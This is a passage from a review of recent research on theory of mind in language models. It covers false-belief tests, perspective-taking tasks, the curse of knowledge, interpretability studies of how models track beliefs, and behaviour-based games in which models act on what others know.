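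Tests of much smaller models show how well a model can do through text prediction alone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In the main experiment, each of 192 passages ended in an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the...", and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible locations. In half of the passages, the character had been present when the object was moved.

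John's presence reliably shifted the probabilities in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models. The best models chose correctly 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The 613 people who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters.

These models are far weaker than the leading ones, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The study is more informative about people. No model's probabilities fully accounted for how John's presence changed people's answers, so people seem to use something that these models had not learned from text, though a larger model might learn it.

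*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether language models can track a person's beliefs as they change during a conversation. A language model generated conversations in which a character changes their mind at a planned point. In one, a customer assumes that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Six models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about what the characters believed before and after the change.

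On average, the models were right about the current belief 63.9% of the time and about the earlier belief 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best of the six, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, worse than guessing, so it was favouring wrong answers, perhaps the new belief. Yet the models usually identified when the belief had changed (67.5%).

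If a leading agent had this weakness, it could misread an instruction that its user gave before learning some new fact, because the instruction made sense only given the user's old belief. But all six models were old or small, and a language model both wrote and checked the material, with no human scores for comparison. Every question also concerned a mental state, so the results don't show whether the weakness is specific to mental states. Models may have just as much trouble recalling any outdated fact, such as the former price of a meal, in which case the weakness is one of memory.

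### Predicting an opponent

In story-based tests, the model only reads about other people's interactions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models play two games and compared them with 251 people. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect of it. A good player therefore has to consider how their choices will affect the employer's next one, and a mathematical model of a player who does this fitted the human choices best.

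GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, which did not differ significantly from the human result. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

The weaker models did better when the researchers had them predict the opponent's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 rose to 27.8 points, level with people, and its predictions were better than chance. Gemini rose to 22.4 even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance, so a higher payoff doesn't always mean a model understands its opponent better. The games also have fixed rules, known payoffs and two or three moves, which makes an opponent's aims much easier to work out than those of a user with an open-ended request.

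### Seeing from another position

Models that accept images do much worse on tests of visual perspective-taking than on stories. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 such models a card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. If the card reads "81" from the camera's side, the right answer is "18". With four options to choose from, the models averaged 9%, well below chance. About three quarters of all answers repeated the camera's view.

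Wang and colleagues tested 24 of these models on each part of the task separately. The models knew that the monkey's view differed from their own 90.4% of the time, but they rotated the characters correctly 26.1% of the time and got the full task right only 10.3% of the time. Models that were better at rotation also did better on the full task (a correlation of 0.75). Knowing that the views differed was uncorrelated with performance on the full task (0.01), partly because most models already knew it. The researchers conclude that models have the separate abilities but cannot combine them. However, rotation accuracy was close to chance, so most of the models could barely rotate the characters at all.

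The answer key may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. From there, a "d" on a transparent card would look like a "b", and on an opaque card the monkey would not see the letter at all. The key gives "p", which is how a "d" looks to someone on the opposite side of a card lying flat. Repeating the camera's view is still wrong, but a model that correctly pictured an upright card would not have had its answer marked correct either.

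Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor, and varied the angle between the person's point of view and the viewer's. When asked how the symbol looked to the person, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or exactly the opposite way, and worse in between. People also find the task harder as the angle grows, but they don't suddenly improve at 180 degrees. The models had probably learned to swap left and right, or 6 and 9, when somebody faces them, a rule that fails at other angles. When they had to say both how the symbol looked and which side it was on, o3 fell from 77% correct at small angles to 31% at the largest.

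Prunty and colleagues also ran the director task. On instructions that involved the director's own sense of direction, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when the hidden slots did not matter and 37% when they did. A version drawn in text characters produced the same pattern, so difficulty interpreting images was not the only cause.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on a simpler director task, without letting them reason in writing first. A screen hid one block from the director. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time. But when the director asked them to move a block, such as the largest, they moved the correct one only 12.0% of the time and usually chose the hidden one. Seven of the nine failed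 in all twelve scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in all twelve. The models that took a control version, where their own view gave the right answer, had almost no trouble with it, so they could see the blocks and follow the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to list the visible blocks and choose one in the same prompt, and the share of correct choices rose to 59.3%. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, found the opposite effect with newer models. Without a question about what the director could see, five of six models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families chose the hidden block in at most 7% of their replies. Adding the question raised that share by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models. Asking them to count the blocks instead had little effect. The two experiments differed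 in models, wording and the use of thinking, and any of these might explain the opposite results. A test that always includes the question can't show how a model would have acted without it.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the question changes how a model interprets the request. In three of the models, the question raised the rate of hidden-block choices by 49 to 88 points when they had to say which block they would move, but by at most 3.6 points when they had to say which block the director *meant*. When the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and so could not be referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies listed the visible blocks correctly but still chose the hidden one.

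They take this to mean that the original prompt was ambiguous, which is reasonable, since people sometimes refer to things they can't see. But the added sentence also supplies the inference that the task is meant to test, much as the worked example did for adults in the study by Wang, Ciranova and colleagues. A person asking for help will rarely add such a sentence. Without it, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model that Guo and colleagues tested, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question about visibility in the prompt.

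Another visual test, by Zhang and colleagues, uses short animations in which two triangles move as if one were coaxing or mocking the other. Adults typically describe such scenes in terms of what the triangles want and think. Their descriptions average 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attribute to the triangles, while those of the nine models averaged 2.3. However, the models were given sixteen still frames in a grid, so they may have missed movements that are obvious in a film.

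### Systematic errors about people

The best-studied predictable error is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what one knows affect one's judgement of what others believe. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults considered a story in which a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all four containers. The adults estimated how likely the girl was to look first in each one. Those who knew that the violin was now in the red container gave red a probability about 11 percentage points higher than those who knew only that it had moved.

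In the workshop anthology *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated this experiment with OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of almost 100% whatever it was told about the violin, so it showed no curse of knowledge. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container between 12% and 35%, and seemed to estimate where the violin might be instead of where the girl thought it was.

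GPT-5 was less accurate about the people who had taken the test. It predicted that they would give blue 80% to 85% on average, but they gave it 59% to 71%. It therefore overestimated how well people keep their own knowledge out of their judgements. Liu and colleagues found that older models similarly overestimated human rationality. The new result covers only one task and one developer's models, but an agent with this error could make the same mistake as the overconfident agent in the backup example, by treating what a user forgot to mention as a deliberate omission.

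Models also show the curse of knowledge when they role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), models played characters who could not hear or understand part of what was said around them. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, so that lucky guesses could be subtracted. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than lucky guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Yet most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived.

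Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but two of them went from near zero to 13 and 21 points when the layout of the scene and the description of the character changed. Giving a model only what its character observes prevents the mistake. This works in a game, where the program records what each character has heard, but an assistant has no such record of what its user knows.

Models also sometimes fail to recognize that a user holds a false belief. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested models with prompts in which a speaker states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes even if the belief is false, but models often disputed the fact instead. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The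 newer models in the study were right about 95% of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, but only 62.6% when it belonged to the speaker.

These models could evidently represent a false belief, since they did so for third parties. Developers train assistants to correct users' misconceptions, and the models may have done so here even though the question didn't call for it. Sally-Anne-style tests would miss this error because they only cover the beliefs of third parties.

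The wording of a test can also affect its results. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when a sentence began "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it began "John looks for the book in the...". "Thinks" leaves open whether John is right, and speakers often choose it when they suspect he is not. The effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so people could have learned it from how others use the word. The word makes readers more likely to answer correctly in a false-belief story and less likely to in a true-belief story.

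### What a pass shows

A model may pass because it has seen the test before. Outsiders usually can't check, because most developers of closed models do not publish their training data. New stories help, but a model may still apply what it has read about an old story to a new one with the same structure. In Yongsatianchot's experiment, GPT-5 mentioned published research in about half of its reasoning traces when predicting people, often citing studies with two containers, although this task had four. GPT-5 was partly recalling psychologists' findings that did not fit the task.

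A model can legitimately use what it has learned from the literature, just as a person who has read about the curse of knowledge may understand colleagues better. But remembered answers may be reliable only in situations like those in the literature, and a test built from the same literature can't show where those answers stop being reliable.

Story-based tests also give the model some of what it would have to work out for itself in real life. Prunty and colleagues point out that a story may simply state that Elsa saw the cat, whereas a real onlooker has to infer this from where she is looking. Most tests then include a direct question about the belief, so the model doesn't have to notice for itself that the belief matters.

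Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to an unclear standard. Some researchers want to know whether models behave as people do, and others whether they carry out the same kind of computation. GPT-5's answers about the violin are excellent if judged as reasoning about a false belief, but they do not match human behaviour, because people are biased and GPT-5 was not. The score alone does not show whether a model meets either standard, since a model might produce the ideal answer by representing the girl's belief or by always naming the first container.

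For someone deciding whether to trust an agent, only its behaviour matters directly. It makes no difference whether the agent works out what a request means the way a human would. The underlying computation matters indirectly, because it helps predict how the agent will behave in untested situations. For example, an agent that always names the first container will be right about where a person will look for an object if the person was out of the room when it was moved, but wrong if the person saw the move.

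Hu and colleagues also warn that many tests measure other things along with theory of mind, which makes failures as hard to interpret as passes. A model that fails on the monkey's card may be bad at rotating letters, and one that fails on the transparent bag may not have worked out that a person can see what is inside. Few tests of models include a control task that could separate these causes, as the false-photograph task does for children. Zhang and colleagues' director task has one, and most of the models they tested failed only when the director's view differed from the model's own. Even on that task, the newer models that Guo and colleagues tested mostly chose correctly until a question about the director's view led them to choose wrongly.

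## Does a model have a separate ability to track beliefs?

Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, can also help separate these causes. If a model had a component that tracked only beliefs, that component could stay weak while the rest of the model improved, which would easily explain a selective deficit. If the model instead tracks beliefs with machinery it also uses for other things, a failure in belief tracking alone is harder to explain.

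### Finding a belief inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can test whether the activations contain specific information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that information from them.

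In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with a small model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of Noor or without her noticing. The story is followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would believe it. Many attention heads carried information about the truth. Most carried none about Noor's belief, but for some heads in the middle layers the probe was right over 80% of the time. Neither the statement nor the sentence about what Noor saw gives the answer by itself, so the model must have combined the two. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Bortoletto and colleagues that such representations become more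 reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the most informative attention heads towards the pattern for a false statement that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Random pushes had little effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, much as extra reasoning effort did with o3-mini.

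### How a model looks up a belief

Causal mediation tests more precisely what a piece of a model's internal state does. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy one piece of its state from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to Llama-3-70B and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. In a second version, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the model's state at the end of the question from the second version into the original. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the state contained the drink itself. When they copied it from layers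 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both versions. The state in those layers evidently contained something like "the first drink mentioned", which in the original story was beer.

From this and similar experiments, Prakash and colleagues reconstructed the procedure:

1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance.
2. It stores the labels of the character and the object alongside the drink that belongs with them.
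3. When a question names a character and an object, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink.
4. It uses that label to fetch the drink.

They call each retrieval a lookback. None of these four steps is specific to beliefs, and the researchers connect them to earlier work on how models keep track of objects and their properties. But when a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model adds a step. It forms a marker for that sentence and later uses it to bring in information about the person observed. Changing the marker can change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. This step looks more specific to minds, but the stories include no cameras or other recording devices, so we can't tell whether the model uses it for those too.

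### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In people, part of the brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of dedicated machinery. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for a similar difference in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They compared three tasks:

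- **Belief.** Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program creates a list `a` and then a second list `b`, and changes an item in `a`. What is that item in `b`? If the program used `b = a.copy()`, then `b` is a separate copy and keeps the old value. If it used `b = a`, both names refer to the same list and `b` has the new value.

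Each task also has a version in which the representation is up to date, for example because Alice watches Bob move the truck. The researchers wanted to separate how a model works out whether the representation has diverged from the world from how it works out the answer. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the representation had diverged, only in the answer, or in both. For each pair, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the other prompt, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed.

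In Qwen, the heads that mattered for divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When the divergence and the answer changed together, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. The order of layers was the same in Gemma, and the correlation was 0.99. So the models seem to first detect that a representation is out of date and then retrieve the matching answer.

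The same heads did this in all three tasks. In Qwen, a head's effect on divergence in the belief task correlated at 0.87 with its effect in the code task and at 0.76 with its effect in the photograph task. To check that the heads also carried the same signal, Sahin and colleagues extracted the divergence signal from each task and added it to 22 heads while the model worked on the other two. The table shows how far this shifted the model's preference, as a percentage of the shift from the task's own signal.

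| Task the model was working on | Belief signal | Photograph signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph signal moved answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the belief signal did, even though the researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on beliefs. When they shuffled the signals among the heads, the answers barely changed. But the signals are far from interchangeable, because the code signal had little effect on answers about photographs, and the belief signal had only about a third of the code signal's effect on answers about code.

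In the stories, an outdated belief always pointed to the first location mentioned, so the heads might simply have been tracking the order of mention. Sahin and colleagues used the Python programs to vary position independently. The heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether `b` was a separate copy (0.85) than with any measure of position (0.21 at most). Swapping the heads' outputs also still changed the model's preference when the answer was at the same position in both programs.

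The link between the two groups of heads is less certain. Adding the divergence signal to true-belief stories just before the later heads made those heads attend more to the old location, but the model switched its answer to the old location only 31% of the time. Removing the signal from false-belief stories made the model answer with the current location only 5% of the time. Some of the information must therefore reach the answer by other routes.

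Sahin and colleagues say their results do not rule out belief-specific circuits elsewhere in the models. They used three simple story templates, with one change in each story, and did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

### The search for belief-specific parts

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found components that models use to report beliefs but not reality. The researchers gave three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored both colours in the same kind of slot, which had no effective label for belief or reality. A second component, which the researchers call a router, selected which colour to report when the model was asked. Models normally completed "The cup is" with the real colour. When the researchers copied in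 the belief router's state from a text about another object, the models gave Anna's colour instead in every case. The separate router for reality could not produce this change. Removing the belief router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

This shows that a model can fail to track what Anna believes while still representing the colour of the cup, but not that the router serves only beliefs. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that a shared router also handles fiction, hypothetical situations, the past and what pictures show, which fits well with the results of Sahin and colleagues.

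The step from what a character saw to what the character believes is more likely to be specific to reasoning about minds. Steele and colleagues found that changing which painter a character had watched changed the belief Qwen2.5-7B attributed to that character in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief directly, adding a sentence about what the character saw made no difference. They have not located the circuit responsible for this step.

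Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report an apparently more dramatic finding in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They identified parameters to which a model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks was especially sensitive, excluded those that mattered most for language in general, and altered the rest. Changing about one parameter in 100,000 lowered Llama-3-8B's average score from 62% to 49% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67% to 43%. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

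But a small set of parameters need not be a theory-of-mind module. The altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode the position of each token, which affects what the attention heads attend to. They found no such parameters in Jamba, which encodes position differently. A false-belief story is hard to follow without knowing the order of events, so disrupting position encoding would lower theory-of-mind scores even if the model had no component for beliefs. The reported drops also exaggerate the typical effect, because they are the largest from a search over many sizes of change.

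Two other teams used a method from brain imaging to select the units that respond differently to stories about minds than to control stories, then switched those units off. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models, using false-belief stories with false-photograph stories as controls. Switching off the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores no more than switching off random units, and less than switching off units selected with arithmetic problems. They used only ten stories of each kind, so their selection may have been poor.

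Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 1,400 items and had more success. In 20 models, switching off the selected units lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatic inference slightly more than switching off a control set did. It lowered scores on entity tracking (following where objects are and what state they are in) by a similar amount. These units therefore seem to help models follow situations in general. The overlap with pragmatic inference matters for intent misreading because it suggests that damage to the shared units would affect how a model interprets requests as well as how it answers false-belief questions.

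### Attributing minds to machines

Theory of mind is separable from the tendency to attribute minds to oneself, animals and machines. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious, and this training could have weakened the models' theory of mind as a side effect. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* by disabling the internal signal that leads three small models to refuse harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models then rated their own consciousness 2.1 points higher and attributed more mind to chatbots (by 2.3 points), robots and other technology (2.1) and animals (1.6). Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly.

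Internal measurements were consistent with this. In Llama-3-8B, training to follow instructions made the direction for attributing minds to non-human things point away from the direction for safety, but it hardly changed the relation between safety and theory of mind.

This is a single dissociation. Whether a robot has a mind is a matter of opinion, and a small intervention may shift an opinion more easily than a skill like theory of mind. One of the three test scores also fell by about four percentage points, which was close to statistical significance, so the intervention could still have a modest effect on theory of mind. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge how well a model understands its user by what it says about its own consciousness.

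### What the two pictures predict

If models had a separate component for tracking beliefs, some of them should fail false-belief stories but handle outdated photographs and copied lists normally. Older autistic children showed this pattern with photographs. Performance on all three should rise and fall together if models use the same mechanism for each.

For simple stories, the evidence favours a shared mechanism. This somewhat weakens the premise that a model can become skilled at carrying out tasks without learning to model the speaker. Programming constantly requires working out whether two names refer to the same list or to separate copies, so training on code may strengthen the mechanism that tracks beliefs, though none of these studies tested that. The studies also examined open-weight models well behind today's leading ones, and mostly looked at answers given without reasoning first.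 A newer model might track beliefs partly in its written reasoning.

A model with a shared mechanism could still have other selective deficits. Suppose a user who doesn't know that last night's backup failed asks an agent to delete the old backups. The agent might recognise that the user's belief is out of date in the same way it recognises that a photograph or list is. It could still misjudge how much the user would mind losing last month's copy, or whether it may delete anything without asking. Those judgments depend on desires and norms, which the experiments on divergence and lookbacks did not cover. In those experiments, the model only had to name a place, a drink or a colour, and never had to choose its own action based on what somebody else believed.

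## Do models act on what they can say about other minds?

In most tests of theory of mind, a model answers questions about people in a story but doesn't have to act on its answers. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) turns the Sally-Anne story into a game in which the model is one of the characters and scores points by acting on what the others know.

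### Ask, tell or pass

The model is player A. B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. All four start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Players in the room know everything that happens there, while players outside know only who enters and leaves. At the end of each scenario, the narrator announces which player must say what a certain container holds. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model may tell another player what is in a container, ask another player, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing.

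One scenario goes like this:

1. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room.
2. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag.
3. The narrator announces that B will have to say what is in the bag.

B would answer "apple" and score nothing. The model saw the swap, so it should give up half a point to tell B about the ball, because B's correct answer would then earn the team a full point. If nobody had touched the bag, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have wasted half a point. If the question were for C, the model should keep quiet (or lie, which the rules allow).

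Ackerman built four tasks from such scenarios. In Teammate Knowledge, B either missed a swap or was in the room to see what the container holds. In True vs False Belief, B has always left, and the model has to work out whether what B last saw in the container is still there. Teammate vs Opponent tests whether the model helps only its own side. In Self Knowledge, the model itself has to name the contents. In half of these scenarios, it has left the room while others stayed, so it should ask B, who knows the answer. Always choosing the same action would score 50% on any of the tasks.

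Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios. Each model played every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people played each scenario once.

Ackerman reports that with thinking off, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task, which is slightly too harsh because GPT-4o scored 90% on Teammate Knowledge. Some of the most recent models matched the human players at acting on what others knew. But none did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, and newer models were no better at this than older ones. People did about equally well on all four tasks. With thinking on, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, including Self Knowledge. In one scenario, for example, C puts an apple in the box and the model leaves, so it doesn't see what happens next. With thinking off, GPT-5 passed its turn. With thinking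 on, it reasoned that the players still inside could have moved the apple, and asked B.

The results from the ten human players don't establish how a model compares with people in general. Ackerman recruited the players through Slack channels about AI alignment, suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than most people, and uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the game is playable.

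### What the controls rule out

A model might fail at this game because it misunderstands the rules, or because it can't work out the best move even when it knows who believes what. To test for these problems, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the same rules and costs. A model might also fail because it can't follow the story, so in another control the models read the usual story but answered a one-word question, such as what B believes the bag contains, instead of choosing an action. Seven of the more successful models took the control with the list, and six of those also took the one with direct questions, all with thinking off.

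| | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate Knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| True vs False Belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Teammate vs Opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | – |

Once they had the list, the models almost always knew when to tell a teammate something and when to save the half point, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain their low score on True vs False Belief. Their answers to the direct questions show they could also follow the story well enough to say what B wrongly believed. Ackerman concludes that the models are weak at tracking what players know in a form they can use to choose an action. The agent that didn't use its own estimate of what "old backups" meant failed in a similar way.

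However, the drop from 99.7% to 64.3% probably exaggerates the problem. The direct question about B's belief covered only scenarios in which the belief was false, and a model could answer it by naming the last thing B saw in the container. B's belief was true in half of the game's scenarios, and in those the models often told B something B already believed. When C put an orange in the bag and B then left, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. To avoid this, a model has to compare what B last saw with what is in the bag now, and none of the direct questions tested that comparison. Some models may therefore have failed to infer that B was right.

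The average also hides a large difference between models. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on True vs False Belief, while the other six scored between 53.3% and 63.3%. So at least one model could do this without thinking.

Weaker models had a more basic problem. Ackerman gave the list to the seven weakest models still available, and their average on True vs False Belief rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. But they answered the direct question about B's false belief correctly 78.6% of the time. Several of them apparently could not turn a stated belief into the right move.

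Ackerman also varied the scenarios to see what the successful models were keeping track of. Adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had small and inconsistent effects with thinking off. Adding changes in what somebody knew or believed lowered the scores, even when the total number of events stayed the same. The models seem to track something like beliefs, but only a limited number of them. However, in Ackerman's example, B's belief becomes false and then true again because objects move between the containers, so a limit on how many object locations the models can track might have the same effect.

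### Knowing what one has missed

The Self Knowledge result is the most striking, but passing is not clearly a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that somebody changed the contents while the model was outside. If the model passes and names what it last saw, it earns 1 − *p* points on average. If it asks B, it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Asking is better only if *p* exceeds 0.5, and the rules don't specify how often objects move.

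In one scenario, DeepSeek-R1 considered whether the other players might have moved a brick. The story mentioned no such move, so the model decided that they had not and passed. This was poor reasoning because, under the rules, the narrator does not describe what happens while a player is outside. But a player who thought a move unlikely would have been right to pass.

The direct question avoids this difficulty because the models didn't have to pay anything and only had to say whether they knew for certain what the container held. They were right just 61.5% of the time, so they do have trouble recognising what they may have missed. The list raised their score in the game to 91.9%, but it also reminded them that "things can happen while you are out of the room", which nearly gives away the answer.

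Ackerman interprets the results as a gap between modelling oneself and modelling others, but the tasks also differ in what the model is shown. When B misses a swap, the model is shown the swap and can infer that B is wrong, whereas when the model is outside, it can infer only that something may have changed. It may have difficulty allowing for events that nobody has mentioned, regardless of who missed them. A fairer comparison would have the model judge whether B might have missed something that the model was not shown either.

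Whatever its cause, this weakness could lead an agent to rely on a list of files it read an hour ago without considering that its user may have changed them since. Ackerman cites evidence that children recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five, when most can already pass the Sally-Anne task.

### Predicting and judging what people do

Knowing what somebody believes is also useful for predicting what they will do and for judging it fairly. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use it for these purposes. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. Models answered three questions about each story:

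- **Mental state.** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgment.** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about mental states, 64.4% about behaviour and 40.0% about judgment. Guessing would give 50% on each. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest judgment score, 65.8%, while GPT-4o scored 15.3%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models consistently judged Mary's action by what was in the can instead of by what she knew.

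In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Asking it to reason step by step did not help, because its reasoning covered the neighbour's safety but not whether the neighbour could know about the snake. Reminding models of their own answer to the mental-state question helped much more, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9% and on judgment from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgment.

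Some of the errors may come from the questions. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "was it sensible given what Mary knew?" or "was it a good idea?", and on the second reading, buying mouldy crisps is unreasonable whatever Mary knew. A story that opens with a hidden snake also suggests that somebody will find it. However, Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three people independently agreed on what the character would do if unaware, so people evidently did not find the behaviour questions very ambiguous.

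The gap also depends heavily on the test. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open-weight models on SimpleToM and three other question sets. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time. On OpenToM, which asks about characters' attitudes and beliefs, the gaps between recognising and applying were at most 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, which follows characters as their mental states change, one model did better at applying than at recognising. SimpleToM's very large gap may therefore depend largely on the kind of story it uses.

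Saxena and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the ability to apply what they recognised or had it but didn't use it. A reminder about the character's mental state raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2% without further training. Showing it questions with their correct answers raised the behaviour score about as much, to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%. This suggests that Llama already had much of the ability to predict behaviour, but that the examples did not teach it a general habit of considering what people know. Saxena and colleagues add that errors that persist after every intervention don't prove that a model lacks the ability, because another intervention might work.

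### Literal and functional theory of mind

In SimpleToM, the model uses what it infers about someone's mental state only to make another prediction or a judgment, and never has to adjust its own behaviour. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt one's own actions to them "functional theory of mind". They argue that most tests measure only the literal kind, because researchers assume that anyone who can predict an opponent's move will use the prediction. That assumption is usually true of people but may not be true of models.

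They measure functional theory of mind as regret, the reward a player loses by not playing the best response to its partner:

Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

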